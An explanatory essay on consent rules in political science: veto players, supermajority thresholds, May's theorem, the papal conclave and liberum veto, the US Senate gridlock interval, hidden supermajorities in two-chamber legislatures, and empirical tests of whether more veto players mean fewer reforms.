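# Veto players, supermajority rules and the entrenchment of the status quo

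## What a consent rule is and how it can favour what already exists

A consent rule allows a change only if named parties, or a set share of a group, agree to it. Constitutions, treaties, company charters and the covenants of housing associations contain such rules. When the required agreement does not come, the existing arrangement usually stays in force, even if most of the people living under it want it gone. This side effect, usually called entrenchment, is largely why political scientists, economists and lawyers have written so much about consent rules.

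If a council of nine members needs five votes to change one of its rules, it takes five opponents to block a change. If it needs six votes, four opponents can block the change, and if it needs all nine, one can. In general, when a change needs q out of n votes, n − q + 1 opponents can block it. With a threshold of five, only a majority can block a change, but raising the threshold to six lets four members keep a rule that the other five want gone.

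The question has recently come up for artificial intelligence, because some researchers propose AI systems that could alter the boundary around a person, group or institution only with consent. Under this consent rule, a system might protect existing holders much as the six-vote council does.

### The basic terms

The status quo is the arrangement in force when someone proposes a change. The default is what takes effect if there is no agreement. The two usually coincide, and many writers use one word for both. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, a comparative study of political institutions, says in a note that his central concept strictly concerns the default, but he keeps "status quo" because the two match most of the time. They differ when, for example, a law expires on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. The law is then the status quo and its absence is the default, so a blocking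 minority can end the arrangement instead of preserving it.

Tsebelis defines a veto player as an individual or collective actor who must agree to a change for it to happen. In the United States, the House, the Senate and the president are veto players for ordinary legislation, although two thirds of both chambers can override the president. On the nine-member council, every member is a veto player under the nine-vote rule, but no single member is under the six-vote rule, because a change can pass without any one of them.

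A veto point, unlike a veto player, is a stage in the procedure at which someone can stop a change. *Political Arenas* (Immergut 1990) compares attempts to expand public health insurance and limit private medical practice in France, Switzerland and Sweden. Doctors with private patients opposed these reforms in all three countries. In Sweden and Switzerland well over 90 percent of doctors belonged to a single association, so organisation cannot explain why the Swiss doctors got much more of what they wanted. They did better because Swiss opponents could take a law to a referendum, where voters rejected national health insurance, while Swedish doctors had almost no such stage to use. French doctors were split among rival unions but also did better than the Swedes, because parliament was weak. Immergut concluded that vetoes belong to political systems rather than to groups as such.

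A supermajority rule requires more than a simple majority, such as two thirds or, at the extreme, unanimity. The rule must also specify what the threshold is a share of, such as votes cast or all members. Vermeule (2005), in *Absolute Voting Rules*, considers a body of 100 members in which 40 vote yes, 20 vote no and 40 abstain or stay away. If only votes cast count, the proposal passes even under a two-thirds rule. If the rule requires a majority of all members, the proposal fails by eleven votes. Abstaining or staying away then has the same effect as voting no, so a majority of all members can be harder to reach than two thirds of votes cast.

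### May's theorem and neutrality

People who call a supermajority rule biased are usually comparing it with simple majority. They usually justify that baseline with a theorem from May (1952), *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*. May proved that when a group chooses between two options, simple majority is the only rule that always gives a result, counting a tie as a result, and also meets three other conditions.

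Anonymity means that only the number of votes for each option matters, so the result stays the same if two members swap ballots. Neutrality means that the rule treats both options alike, so if every voter switches sides, the result switches too. Positive responsiveness means that extra support never hurts an option, and that one voter moving towards an option breaks a tie in its favour.

Suppose four members of the council vote for the change, four vote against and one abstains. If all eight voters switch sides, the totals stay the same, so the result must be the same by anonymity and the opposite by neutrality. Only a tie satisfies both conditions. If the ninth member then votes for the change, it must win five to four by positive responsiveness, and further support cannot undo that. The same reasoning applies to the opposing side, so a bare majority must be enough to pass or defeat the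 change.

With nine voters and a threshold of six, the argument fails because the rule is no longer neutral. If five vote for the change and four against, the old rule stays. If everyone switches sides, the old rule still stays, although neutrality requires the result to reverse. Four votes are enough to keep the old rule, while its rival needs six. *Special Majorities Rationalized* (Goodin and List 2003) traces the familiar complaint about conservative bias to this gap. The default can prevail with far less support than its rivals need, even if nobody votes for it. The paper quotes the political theorist Brian Barry's objection that the status quo could not have mustered the required majority either.

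In practice, simple majority can also slightly favour the status quo. May's theorem allows a tie, but a council must still decide which rule applies after one. If it keeps the old rule, that rule stays in force with only half the votes.

*More on Supermajority Rules*, a defence of supermajorities in Law & Liberty, argues that the loss of neutrality proves only that the privileged option needs a justification. That seems right, and Goodin and List agree, though they add that the size of the advantage needs justifying as well as its direction. Most people accept both for criminal juries, where the default is acquittal, but it is much less obvious that an existing tax code or zoning map deserves the same presumption.

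### Supermajorities that favour neither side

A high threshold does not have to favour the status quo. Goodin and List distinguish ordinary, asymmetrical supermajority rules from symmetrical ones, under which every option, including keeping the status quo, needs the same supermajority. On the council, it would take six votes either to change the rule or to confirm it, and a five-to-four split would decide nothing.

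Their example is a drug with mild benefits and mild side effects. The state licenses it as a treatment only if it is 90 percent certain that the drug works, and bans it only if it is 90 percent certain that the drug does more harm than good. Otherwise, shops may sell it as a folk remedy without official endorsement. Neither side wins by default because undecided cases have this third option.

Often there is no such third position. Goodin and List prove that no rule can combine a veto for minorities, equal treatment of both options, and a verdict whenever one option has more votes than the other. In the council, if any four members can stop a change, equal treatment means that any four can also stop the council from confirming the old rule. On a five-to-four vote, each side can block the other, so no verdict is possible. Goodin and List suggest ways of filling the gap, such as letting judges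 extrapolate from earlier decisions or leaving the matter to the member states of a federation. But something has to apply in the meantime, and if it is the old rule, the two options are again treated unequally.

### The papal two-thirds rule and the liberum veto

The best-known symmetrical rule is probably the one for electing popes. In 1179 the Third Lateran Council, an assembly of bishops, decreed that if the cardinals could not agree unanimously, the candidate whom two thirds accepted would be pope. Anyone who claimed the office with the support of only the remaining third faced excommunication. According to the translation in Medieval Sourcebook's *Lateran III*, the bishops explained that this office needed a special rule because a higher authority could settle disputes over which side should prevail in other church elections, but there was no authority above the pope.

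The two-thirds rule made decisions easier when it replaced the ideal of unanimity. In *Counting the Many*, a history and critique of supermajority rules, Schwartzberg argues that these rules began as a way to cope with human error and stubborn disagreement under unanimity, and that people have come to value them chiefly as a restraint on majorities only in the past two centuries. Whether a two-thirds rule makes agreement harder or easier depends on which rule the group would otherwise use.

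Papal elections also have no default winner. If nobody reaches two thirds, the cardinals keep voting until someone does, as *Electing the pope* (Ponsatí and Zápal, 2026) describes. In 2005, 115 cardinals were present and a candidate needed 77 votes, so 39 cardinals could block any candidate but could not elect their own. Pope John Paul II had changed the rules in 1996 to allow a simple majority to elect a pope after 30 ballots. A bloc of 58 could then, in principle, wait out those ballots and elect its candidate without persuading anyone else. Benedict XVI, the only pope elected while that provision was in effect, restored the two-thirds requirement for every ballot.

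The Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth kept a unanimity rule in its parliament, the Sejm, and existing law stayed in force when deputies failed to agree. The liberum veto allowed one deputy to end a session by objecting and void every bill the session had already approved. A deputy first used it to break up a session in 1652. Under King Augustus III, who reigned from 1733 to 1763, only one Sejm completed its work. The constitution of 3 May 1791 abolished the veto. Rival magnates and neighbouring powers supplied much of the motive for obstruction, but the veto made obstruction easy, because anyone who wanted to keep the existing laws, taxes and army had to win over only one deputy. Deadlock in the Sejm gave opponents of reform what they wanted, unlike deadlock in a conclave, which leaves empty an office that the cardinals want to fill.

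### A bias in the rule or in the voters

Pongou and Tondji (2020), in *Political Design Meets Policy Complexity*, use the phrase "institutional status quo bias" for the advantage that supermajority rules can give to existing policy. The word "institutional" distinguishes this advantage from what psychologists and economists also call status quo bias, which is people's tendency to prefer an option simply because they already have it.

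A supermajority threshold and members' attachment to the existing rule can each keep that rule in place. Suppose five council members prefer rule A, four prefer rule B, and none of them cares which came first. If a change needs six votes, whichever rule is in force stays in force, even though no one's preferences have changed. Now suppose that B is in force, a change needs only five votes, and one member who would have picked A on a fresh choice has grown attached to B through long use. B survives again, five to four, although the voting rule is neutral.

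Lowering the threshold would fix the problem in the first council but not in the second. An observer who knows only that B survived cannot tell which council it was, and a real council may well have both problems at once.

### Rarer changes, smaller changes and protected incumbents

Discussions of consent rules often treat three claims as one, though each needs its own evidence: that the rules make change rarer, that they make the changes that do pass smaller, and that they benefit incumbents. An incumbent here is whoever holds the office, property, right or advantage that the status quo confers.

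Raising the number of votes a change needs can remove options from the set of changes that could pass (the "winset") but never add any, because any change with six supporters also has five. How often change actually happens also depends on how many proposals people make and how far they trim them to win votes. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) gives the example of the European Union, whose governments in practice decided by unanimity until the Single European Act of 1987 brought qualified majority voting into use. Hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and the single market was complete within five years. The timing fits his theory well, but the governments had also just committed themselves to a single market, and some of those laws would probably have passed under unanimity too.

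Tsebelis is mostly concerned with the size of changes. He defines policy stability as the impossibility of significant departures from the status quo, which is compatible with a steady flow of minor ones. His example is American health care, where President Clinton's ambitious plan failed in Congress but small reforms later passed. A count of laws passed would not show this stability. Change can also be rare and large, if politicians who seldom reach agreement save up their demands and settle them in one package.

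Whether incumbents gain depends on what the status quo is and who would lose if it changed, so it cannot be inferred from either pattern. Tsebelis expects many veto players to preserve high budget deficits in Italy and low ones in Switzerland. In *The Filibuster Does Not Protect Minority Interests*, a review of Schwartzberg's book in The New Republic, the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule concludes that the effect of supermajority rules on minorities depends on which minority is in question and what the status quo is at the time of the vote.

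Two of Schwartzberg's cases show how a supermajority rule can protect whoever benefits from the existing law. In 2005, 57.7 percent of voters in British Columbia supported a new electoral system, but it failed because the government required 60 percent. This benefited the parties and politicians who did well under the old system. In 2008, 52.3 percent of voters in California approved Proposition 8, which ended same-sex marriage there under a simple-majority rule. Same-sex couples had gained the right to marry only in May of that year, through a court ruling, but that right was already part of the status quo, and British Columbia's 60 percent threshold would have protected it.

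## Working out who can block a change and which changes can pass

Whether a change can pass depends on which people and bodies must approve it (the veto players) and what they want. Two parties that want nearly the same thing can agree on many alternatives to the current policy, while two with opposite aims may agree on none. Tsebelis (1995) built a theory around this difference in *Decision Making in Political Systems* and later expanded it into the book *Veto Players*. To apply the theory, one lists the veto players, places the status quo and each player's preferred policy on a scale, and looks for alternatives that all the players prefer to the status quo.

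### Listing the veto players

A list of veto players starts with the constitution, which names the institutional ones, such as a president or a legislative chamber. The parties in a governing coalition are partisan veto players. The constitution may not mention them, but a government that depends on three parties usually cannot pass a law that one of them rejects. When the same majority wins every vote in a chamber, Tsebelis therefore counts the parties in that majority instead of the chamber. For Germany, that means listing the parties that form the majority in the lower house, then adding any other party whose votes a bill needs to pass the upper house.

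What passes can depend on whether the majority is stable. Suppose a parliament has five equal parties, which want tax rates of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 percent. If any three can join forces, a rate of 4 percent will not last, because the parties at 5, 7 and 9 can raise it. But if the parties at 1, 3 and 5 govern together and act only by agreement, the rate stays at 4 because the party at 5 rejects any cut and its two partners reject any rise. The parliament decides by simple majority in both cases, but the stable coalition makes each of its three members a veto player, whereas no party is one when any three can join forces.

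Immergut's veto points, by contrast, are stages in the procedure. In *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results*, Immergut (1990) follows a bill from the executive to parliament and, in some countries, on to the voters, and checks at each stage whether the people there can overturn the previous stage's decision. Members of parliament can do so when the government has no stable majority or its parties lack discipline, as in France under the Fourth Republic. In Sweden the Social Democrats had majorities in both chambers, so parliament was not a veto point even though it could formally have rejected any bill.

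As the Swedish case shows, Immergut considers both the stages and who holds the seats. But she does not place anyone's preferred policy on a scale, so her method cannot determine how far a change could go. It is more useful to a doctors' association deciding whom to lobby than to someone trying to predict what a health law will contain.

### Three veto players on a line

Suppose three veto players must all agree to change a tax rate. They prefer 2, 4 and 7 percent, and each likes a rate better the closer it is to her own figure. If the current rate is anywhere from 2 to 7 percent, it cannot change, because the player at 7 rejects any cut and the player at 2 rejects any rise. These rates form the core, meaning the positions that no permitted coalition can replace once they are in force.

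Now suppose the current rate is 9. All three players want a cut, but they disagree about its size. The player at 7 is two points from the current rate, and a rate of 5 would be just as far from her, so she accepts anything between 5 and 9 and rejects anything lower. The other two would accept deeper cuts, so they add no further limit. The winset, the set of rates that could replace 9, is everything between 5 and 9.

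The players may cut the rate more than once. If they settle on 8, the rate is still outside the core, so they could later agree on any rate between 6 and 8. Once the rate reaches 7 or less, it stays where it is.

Adding a fourth veto player who prefers 6 changes nothing. With the rate at 9, she accepts anything between 3 and 9, which includes everything the others could agree on. Under what Tsebelis calls the absorption rule, a veto player whose preferred policy lies between those of the others has no effect on what can pass, so even fifty extra players between 2 and 7 would make no difference. A fourth player at 8, however, accepts only rates between 7 and 9, so the winset shrinks by half and the core now runs from 2 to 8.

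Placing the status quo may be the hardest step with real laws. In a country where last year's budget continues until legislators pass a new one, that budget is the status quo. But a bill on workers' health might replace parts of several older laws that different governments passed. Tsebelis accepts that in such cases an analyst may be able to locate the status quo only after seeing what the new law covers.

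### Thresholds and the voters who decide

Many consent rules set a threshold without naming anyone whose agreement is necessary. Suppose nine voters prefer tax rates of 1, 2 and so on up to 9, and a change needs q votes. Voters who want a higher rate than the current one favour a small rise, and those who want a lower rate favour a small cut. The current rate is in the core if neither group has q members. Larger changes need no separate check, because anyone who would accept a large change would also accept a small one in the same direction.

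If the current rate is x, x − 1 voters prefer a lower rate and 9 − x prefer a higher one. A cut fails if x − 1 is smaller than q, so x is at most q. A rise fails if 9 − x is smaller than q, so x is at least 10 − q. For any number of voters n, counted from the low end, the core therefore runs from the preferred policy of voter n + 1 − q to that of voter q.

| Votes needed | Rates that cannot move (the core) | Rates that could replace 8 |
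|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 only | between 2 and 8 |
| 6 | 4 to 6 | between 4 and 8 |
| 7 | 3 to 7 | between 6 and 8 |
| 8 | 2 to 8 | none |
| 9 | 1 to 9 | none |

In each row, the last column depends on a single voter. If the rate is 8 and a cut needs six votes, its supporters must win over the voter at 6, who will accept nothing lower than 4. If it needs seven votes, they must win over the voter at 7, who will accept nothing lower than 6. Each additional vote has to come from someone closer to the status quo, who wants less change.

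### The gridlock interval in the US Senate

In *Pivotal Politics*, Krehbiel applies this reasoning to the United States Congress. He argues that the decisive vote on a bill is usually the one needed to end a filibuster or override a presidential veto, rather than the one that completes a simple majority. In a filibuster, senators prolong debate to keep a bill from reaching a vote.

Since 1975, ending a filibuster has generally required 60 of the 100 senators, so n is 100 and q is 60. If we order the senators from the most liberal, at position 1, to the most conservative, at position 100, the core runs from the 41st senator to the 60th. Blocking a bill takes 41 senators, not the 40 that Tsebelis gives, because if only 40 objected, the other 60 could end the debate.

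A presidential veto extends the core on one side. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes if all 100 senators vote. A conservative president would veto a liberal change, so it needs the support of the 67th senator instead of the 60th. The president would sign a conservative change, so the filibuster remains the only obstacle to it. *Revolving Gridlock*, a book on Congress from Carter to Clinton that builds on Krehbiel's model, calls the extended core the gridlock region. It runs from the 41st senator to the 67th under a conservative president and from the 34th to the 60th under a liberal one. Under a conservative president, a policy at the position of the 67th senator can therefore survive even if 66 senators want to make it more liberal.

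Two details can move the edge. If the president is closer to the centre than the 67th senator, the president's position sets the edge, because a bill that satisfies the president needs no override. The House must also vote to override, and if its decisive member is further from the centre than the Senate's, that member sets the edge (Miller 2017, *Executive Veto Power and Constitutional Design*).

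*Revolving Gridlock* uses the minimum wage as its main example. In 1977 Congress voted to raise it in steps from $2.30 an hour to $3.35. President Carter later asked Congress to delay the step due in January 1980, but it did not. Under President Reagan, the Senate had enough liberals to filibuster a cut but far too few to override a veto of a further rise. In September 1988, 53 senators voted to end a filibuster against a rise, seven short of the 60 needed.

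Meanwhile inflation reduced what $3.35 could buy. The legal status quo stayed the same, but its practical effect became more conservative every year, which suited the senators who opposed a higher wage. Eventually the wage fell so far behind prices that it lay outside the gridlock region, and an increase passed under a Republican president. A fixed rule can thus leave the core without anyone voting to change it.

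The limits of the gridlock region do not depend on whether one party controls both Congress and the presidency. Krehbiel therefore expects gridlock under unified as well as divided government, and most successful bills to have bipartisan support. The model assumes that senators and presidents are willing to use their blocking powers. *Revolving Gridlock* acknowledges that they may hesitate if voters punish obstruction, although a senator whose constituents dislike a bill may gain votes by stopping it.

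### Distance, number and cohesion

Many proposals cannot be placed on a single scale. Suppose the current budget spends 8 on roads and 6 on schools. Parties A, B and C all want to spend 2 on schools, but they want 5, 8 and 11 respectively for roads. Each party accepts any budget that is closer to its preferred budget than the current one is. On a graph with road spending on one axis and school spending on the other, these budgets fill a circle centred on the party's preferred budget, with the current budget on its edge. The winset is the area where the veto players' circles overlap.

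This comparison of the overlaps covers only budgets that spend 2 on schools. Party A's preferred budget differs from the current one by 3 on roads and 4 on schools, so the distance between them is 5, and A accepts road spending between 0 and 10. B's preferred budget is 4 away from the current one, and B accepts between 4 and 12. C's is 5 away, and C accepts between 6 and 16. Road spending can end up anywhere between 4 and 10 if A and B are the veto players, but only between 6 and 10 if A and C are.

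Adding B to A and C leaves the range at 6 to 10, because B is absorbed. Ten parties spaced between A and B would leave more room for change than A and C alone. The distance between veto players can therefore matter more than their number.

In two dimensions, the absorption rule covers any player inside the shape whose corners are the other players' preferred points. Tsebelis proves this by contradiction. He supposes that all the others prefer some new policy to the status quo, but the player inside the shape does not. A line separates the points closer to the new policy from the points closer to the status quo. All the other players are on the new policy's side of the line, so the whole shape is too. The player inside must then also prefer the new policy, which contradicts the assumption.

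A veto player may also be a group whose members disagree, such as a party or a legislative chamber. Tsebelis calls the similarity of members' preferences cohesion, and its effect depends on the group's voting rule. Suppose three committee members decide by simple majority, and their preferred points form an equilateral triangle centred on the status quo. Any two of them would gain by moving the policy towards the point halfway between them, and two votes are enough to pass the change. The larger the triangle, the further they can move the policy. If all three preferred the status quo, nothing could pass. Under simple majority, a more cohesive group therefore tends to allow less change.

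For larger groups, Tsebelis measures the spread with the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every line for which no majority of members lies strictly to either side. If the yolk has radius r and its centre is at distance d from the status quo, every option that a majority could prefer to the status quo lies within d + 2r of that centre. In a large chamber r is usually small, so an analyst can often treat the chamber as one person at the centre of the yolk. This approximation leaves out majority cycles, in which every option loses to some other.

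Under a supermajority rule, cohesion has the opposite effect. With nine voters at 1 to 9, a seven-vote threshold gives a core from 3 to 7. If the same voters move closer together, to half-point intervals from 3 to 7, the third voter is at 4 and the seventh is at 6, so the core shrinks to that range. Change becomes easier because the voters whose support it needs are closer to the middle. Whether unity within a party or chamber helps or hinders change therefore depends on the threshold.

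### Who makes the proposal

Which policy in the winset replaces the status quo depends on agenda control, the power to decide which proposal the others vote on. If the veto players are again at 2, 4 and 7 and the current tax rate is 9, the winset lies between 5 and 9. A player who can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer proposes the point in the winset that she likes best. The player at 7 proposes 7, while the players at 2 and 4 both propose a rate just above 5.

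A fourth player at 6 had no effect as a veto player, but if she proposes the rate, it will be 6. An analyst who drops an absorbed player from the list of vetoes still needs to check whether that player makes the proposals. Agenda control matters less when the winset is smaller. If the fourth player is at 8, even the player at 2 cannot get a rate below 7. As Tsebelis points out, if nothing can pass, who proposes makes no difference.

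Tsebelis questions the usual view of presidents and parliaments by looking at who controls the agenda. In a parliamentary system, the government writes most bills and has procedural advantages that keep the final law close to its proposal. In a presidential system, the legislature usually writes the bill, and the president can only sign or veto it. Tsebelis therefore thinks the legislature has the upper hand on ordinary legislation, although presidents may dominate foreign policy and public debate.

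Referendums can remove every veto player except the voters. If a president can put a question directly to the voters, only they have to prefer the proposal to the status quo, and the president can choose the version he likes best among those they would accept. To do this, he needs a good estimate of what voters want. Charles de Gaulle misjudged it in 1969, when French voters rejected his proposal.

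Miller examines how a veto changes the content of a bill. Suppose the status quo is 0, the median legislator wants 8 and the president wants 2. The president prefers anything between 0 and 4 to the status quo, so the legislature passes a bill just below 4 and the president signs it. Now suppose the legislature can override a veto, and the member whose vote would decide the override wants 3. She prefers anything between 0 and 6 to the status quo, so the legislature can enact a bill just below 6 even if the president vetoes it.

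A credible veto threat gives the president some of this advantage. If there is no override and the president can commit to vetoing every bill except one at 2, the legislature will pass a bill at 2, because it prefers that to 0. With an override, the threat fails and the legislature still gets a result just below 6. Miller notes that it is unclear how a president could make such a threat believable, since he would have to reject bills he prefers to the status quo.

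The president doesn't have to veto a bill in any of these cases, but the veto power changes the result in most of them. In Miller's model, vetoes are more likely when players are unsure what the others will accept. The number of vetoes is therefore a poor measure of how much influence the veto gives.

Giving a player more control can also prevent a change that everyone wants. Suppose the status quo is 0, the median legislator wants 3, and the president wants 8 and may rewrite any bill before it takes effect. The president would turn any bill into one at 8, which the median legislator likes less than 0, so the legislature passes nothing. Both the median legislator and the president prefer 4 to 0, and the legislature could pass a bill at 4 if the president could make a binding promise not to rewrite it.

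### Two chambers as a hidden supermajority

Proposers can face a higher threshold in practice than the rulebook sets. Absences raise it when a rule requires a majority of all members, and a party that votes against everything has a similar effect. In a parliament of six equal parties, any four form a majority, but if one party opposes every bill, proposers need four of the remaining five.

Przeworski (2009) shows in *Neutrality, Supermajority, and Its Institutional Implementations* that two chambers can create a hidden supermajority requirement even if each decides by simple majority. Suppose a legislature has 100 members in two chambers of 50, and 60 members support a bill. If 30 supporters sit in each chamber, the bill passes both. If 36 sit in the lower chamber and 24 in the upper, it fails in the upper chamber.

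Let p* be the lower chamber's share of all seats, and let p be the share of the bill's supporters who sit there. If p is larger than p*, the upper chamber is the obstacle, because it has fewer supporters than its size would suggest. To win more than half of its seats, the bill needs a share of the whole legislature greater than

½ × (1 − p*) / (1 − p).

If two chambers are the same size and 60 percent of a bill's supporters sit in one of them, the bill needs the support of more than 62.5 percent of all members to pass both. In the US Congress, the House of Representatives has about 81 percent of the seats. If 86 percent of a bill's supporters sit there, the bill needs roughly two thirds of all members to pass both chambers. If the supporters are spread in proportion to the seats, a bare majority of all members is enough. An even spread is less likely when the chambers are elected by different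 methods.

The same effect appears when policies lie on a line. If the median member of one chamber prefers 4 and the median member of the other prefers 6, no policy between 4 and 6 can change, because the first chamber rejects any increase and the second rejects any cut. The six-vote rule for nine voters produced the same core. But the number of votes a bill needs is less predictable with two chambers than under the six-vote rule, because it depends on how the bill's supporters are divided between the chambers.

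Przeworski also reports an estimate by Iaryczower, Katz and Saiegh that a bill starting in the House needs a majority of about four fifths there for the Senate to pass it. Together with half the Senate, that is 74.4 percent of Congress. In their model, unlike in his formula, senators treat the size of the House majority as evidence of the bill's quality, so the estimate does not measure the effect of different elections alone.

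Przeworski finds that at the end of the twentieth century about 80 percent of representative institutions had either a second chamber with influence over legislation or someone outside the legislature, such as a president, who could block it. The figure excludes courts but includes some chambers and presidents that could only delay a law. Because of such obstacles, a constitution that doesn't require a two-thirds majority may still make change about as difficult as one that does.

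### Common mistakes

It is easy to overcount veto players by including those that always agree with another. A French president whose own party controls parliament is absorbed, meaning not counted separately, because the president's powers add no obstacle to change. When Socialist President François Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority in the 1980s, he refused to sign government ordinances, a kind of decree, and the government had to pass the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws. France therefore had an extra veto player on ordinances in those years, although its constitution had not changed.

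Analysts can also dismiss a veto player too quickly. *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* (Ganghof 2003) gives the example of Germany's Constitutional Court. Tsebelis expects courts to be absorbed in most cases, because parties choose judges who share their views. German parties and judges agreed on the principle of taxing different kinds of income equally. But the parties also had to think about budgets, elections and economic efficiency, so they almost always preferred to treat some incomes differently. The judges had to apply the principle, and the court became an important veto player on taxes.

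Some vetoes do not appear in any constitution. In practice, a powerful minister or a group of army officers may be able to stop a change, and a government may need a coalition partner's goodwill even when it does not need that party's votes. For this last reason, Tsebelis treats all coalition parties as veto players, though he allows that a party may sometimes let a policy pass to avoid a crisis. Other political scientists think that larger-than-necessary coalitions outvote member parties quite often, so an analyst has to decide which view fits the case.

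Formal opportunities to block a change can also go unused, and counting them can give the wrong prediction about whether it will pass. *Veto Points Revisited* (2021) compares market-oriented health reforms in Slovakia and Hungary. The Slovak opposition had more veto points available, but the government passed radical reforms between 2002 and 2004 with little difficulty. Hungary's government failed between 2006 and 2008 even though its opposition had few formal ways to stop it. The article attributes the difference to how stable relations were among the parties and between parties and voters.

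This freedom to add or remove players can make explanations circular. Ganghof warns that a researcher who chooses the players and their preferences after seeing the result can nearly always find a veto to explain it. He discusses a study of British pension reform in which a powerful government made concessions, which the researcher explained by splitting the executive into separate players. The government may instead have learned that the reform would cost more money or lose more votes than it had expected. To avoid this problem, the analyst needs evidence other than the outcome itself to show who could block a change and what they wanted.

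The basic theory also assumes that players care only about policy. Ganghof and Schulze state this explicitly in *Institutionen und Vetospieler*, and also that everyone is assumed to have full information. But a political party may also want to win the next election or stay in government. Ganghof represents these motives with a "sacrifice ratio", which is the greatest distance from its preferred policy that a player would accept, divided by the distance between that preferred policy and the status quo.

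With the status quo at 9 and players at 2, 4 and 7, the player at 7 normally accepts anything between 5 and 9. It tolerates policies up to two points from its preferred policy, and the status quo is also two points away, so the ratio of the two distances is one. If this player is an opposition party that loses votes whenever the government gets something done, its ratio might be one half. It would then accept only policies between 6 and 8, and the winset would shrink to that range. If it is instead a small coalition partner that benefits from being in office, its ratio might be 1.5. It would then accept a policy as low as 4, even though it likes that policy less than the status quo.

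These motives can also explain vetoes that make little sense in terms of policy. Miller describes "blame-game" politics, in which Congress passes a popular bill because it hopes the president will veto it and lose support. Neither side is then looking for a policy both would accept, even if one exists.

Not all parties outside government want it to fail. For most of the period after 1962, minor parties and independents held the decisive votes in Australia's Senate. They had almost no chance of winning seats in the lower house, let alone governing, so they had little to gain from making the government look ineffective. Ganghof argues that they mainly wanted to revise bills and avoid a reputation for obstruction, which made them easier to bargain with than the main opposition party would have been in the same position.

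## Checking whether more vetoes mean fewer changes

If the theory is right, a coalition whose parties want very different things should pass fewer important laws than one whose parties nearly agree, though not necessarily fewer minor ones. To test this, researchers need a list of important laws, and someone has to decide which laws belong on it.

In an influential early test, Tsebelis (1999) identified 75 significant laws on working time and working conditions in 15 Western European countries between 1981 and 1991, and measured the ideological distance between the most extreme parties in each government. Governments whose parties were further apart passed fewer of these laws. Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017) point out in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* that the result was less clear when he separated the types of government. The relationship was negative for every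 type, but statistically significant only for minimal winning cabinets, which are coalitions that would lose their majority if any one party left. The sample contained only about one law per country every two years and few cabinets of the other types, so Tsebelis could not tell whether the theory failed for those types or whether he had too few cases.

Later studies of lawmaking gave mixed results. According to Angelova and colleagues, Becher studied labour market reforms in 20 democracies from 1973 to 2000 and found that veto players limited how far ministers could set the agenda. Kreppel examined all bills introduced in Italy from the 1950s to the 1990s and found that fewer passed when more parties were in government, but did not separate important bills from trivial ones. Conley and Bekafigo found only a marginal effect of ideological distance on the number of significant bills introduced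 in Ireland between 1949 and 2000. Boockmann studied whether 17 industrialised democracies ratified 52 conventions of the International Labour Organization and found no support for the theory. Ratification may be unusual, because a country whose laws already meet a convention can ratify it without changing them.

Studies of budgets support the theory more consistently. Tsebelis and Chang studied 19 mostly rich countries from 1973 to 1990 and found that budgets changed less when the veto players were further apart. Other researchers found that countries with many veto players tend to keep their existing deficit or inflation rate, whether high or low. Budget figures show the size of each change, so researchers don't have to judge which changes are important. But spending can also change without a new decision, such as when a recession puts more people on unemployment benefit.

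### Reforms in thirteen European countries

Angelova and colleagues put together a much longer list of reforms. Their research assistants read more than 1,000 country reports from the Economist Intelligence Unit, which writes for businesses, and checked them against more than 200 OECD economic surveys. They recorded about 5,600 measures on welfare, labour, taxation and the economy in 13 Western European countries from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s.

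A measure counted only if it changed a specific policy. A new five-day qualifying period for unemployment benefit counted, but a statement that the government had started to fight unemployment did not. The assistants counted each measure in a package separately. One part of Germany's Hartz labour reforms subsidised jobs for unemployed people aged 55 and over and loosened their employment protection, so it counted as two measures.

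The researchers then counted the measures in each country in each year. The 291 country-years had an average of 17.66 measures, with a range from 1 to 52. The researchers used election manifestos to place parties on a left-right scale. The distance between a cabinet's leftmost and rightmost parties ranged from zero, for a single-party government, to 4.55.

The statistical model compares each country with itself in different years. This removes the influence of anything about a country that stays the same, such as a permanent second chamber, but it also prevents the model from estimating such a chamber's effect. The main results therefore concern vetoes held by governing parties, not vetoes written into constitutions.

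Across all types of cabinet, each extra unit of distance was associated with 0.33 fewer measures a year. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.38 fewer to 0.73 more, so the result did not support the theory in its pure form, which treats every governing party as a veto player. When the researchers separated minimal winning cabinets from the rest, the effect appeared only in the minimal winning ones.

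| What differs | Reform measures per year | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| One more unit of distance within a minimal winning cabinet | 1.74 fewer | 0.80 to 2.69 fewer |
| One more unit of distance within any other cabinet | 0.48 more | 0.71 fewer to 1.67 more |
| One more unit of distance between a government and its predecessors | 1.92 more | 0.71 to 3.12 more |
| The economy shrinks that year | 3.40 more | 1.07 to 5.74 more |
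| Unemployment is above 11.6 percent | 3.25 more | 0.10 to 6.39 more |

The increase in reforms associated with a recession is thus about as large as the decrease associated with two units of distance in a minimal winning cabinet. The most divided of these cabinets were much further apart. A distance of 3.34, which only one country-year in twenty exceeded, goes with 5.6 fewer reforms a year than a distance of zero, or almost a third of the average.

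A change in the government's ideology has an effect of similar size in the other direction. A government that differs sharply from its predecessors adopts about 4.4 more measures a year than one that closely resembles them. Austria, for example, had a burst of reform in 2000, when a coalition of the People's Party and the Freedom Party replaced a long-standing centrist one. A divided coalition may therefore still change a great deal if it takes over from a government with very different aims.

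### Why the type of cabinet matters

Suppose a parliament has 100 seats, and parties with 30 and 25 seats govern together. Neither can pass a law without the other unless it finds votes elsewhere, so both are veto players, and the distance between their policy positions should affect how easily they can change the law. If the cabinet instead has three parties, with 40, 15 and 8 seats, the smallest cannot stop a bill that the other two support, because they have 55 votes without it. But if the smallest party has the most extreme views, including it still increases the measured distance within the cabinet.

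A measure based on the cabinet has the opposite problem with minority governments, because it omits parties whose votes the government needs. A party that governs alone with 45 seats has an ideological distance of zero, which suggests it can pass whatever it likes, but it needs at least six votes from other parties.

Tsebelis answers that an oversized coalition still needs the goodwill of partners whose votes it can spare, and that a minority government tends to be in the political centre, where it can look for support on either side. Strøm, another political scientist, doubts that a small, extreme party in an oversized coalition can credibly threaten to resign, since it would lose its ministries and probably not find a better coalition to join. The results for the 13 countries fit Strøm's argument better.

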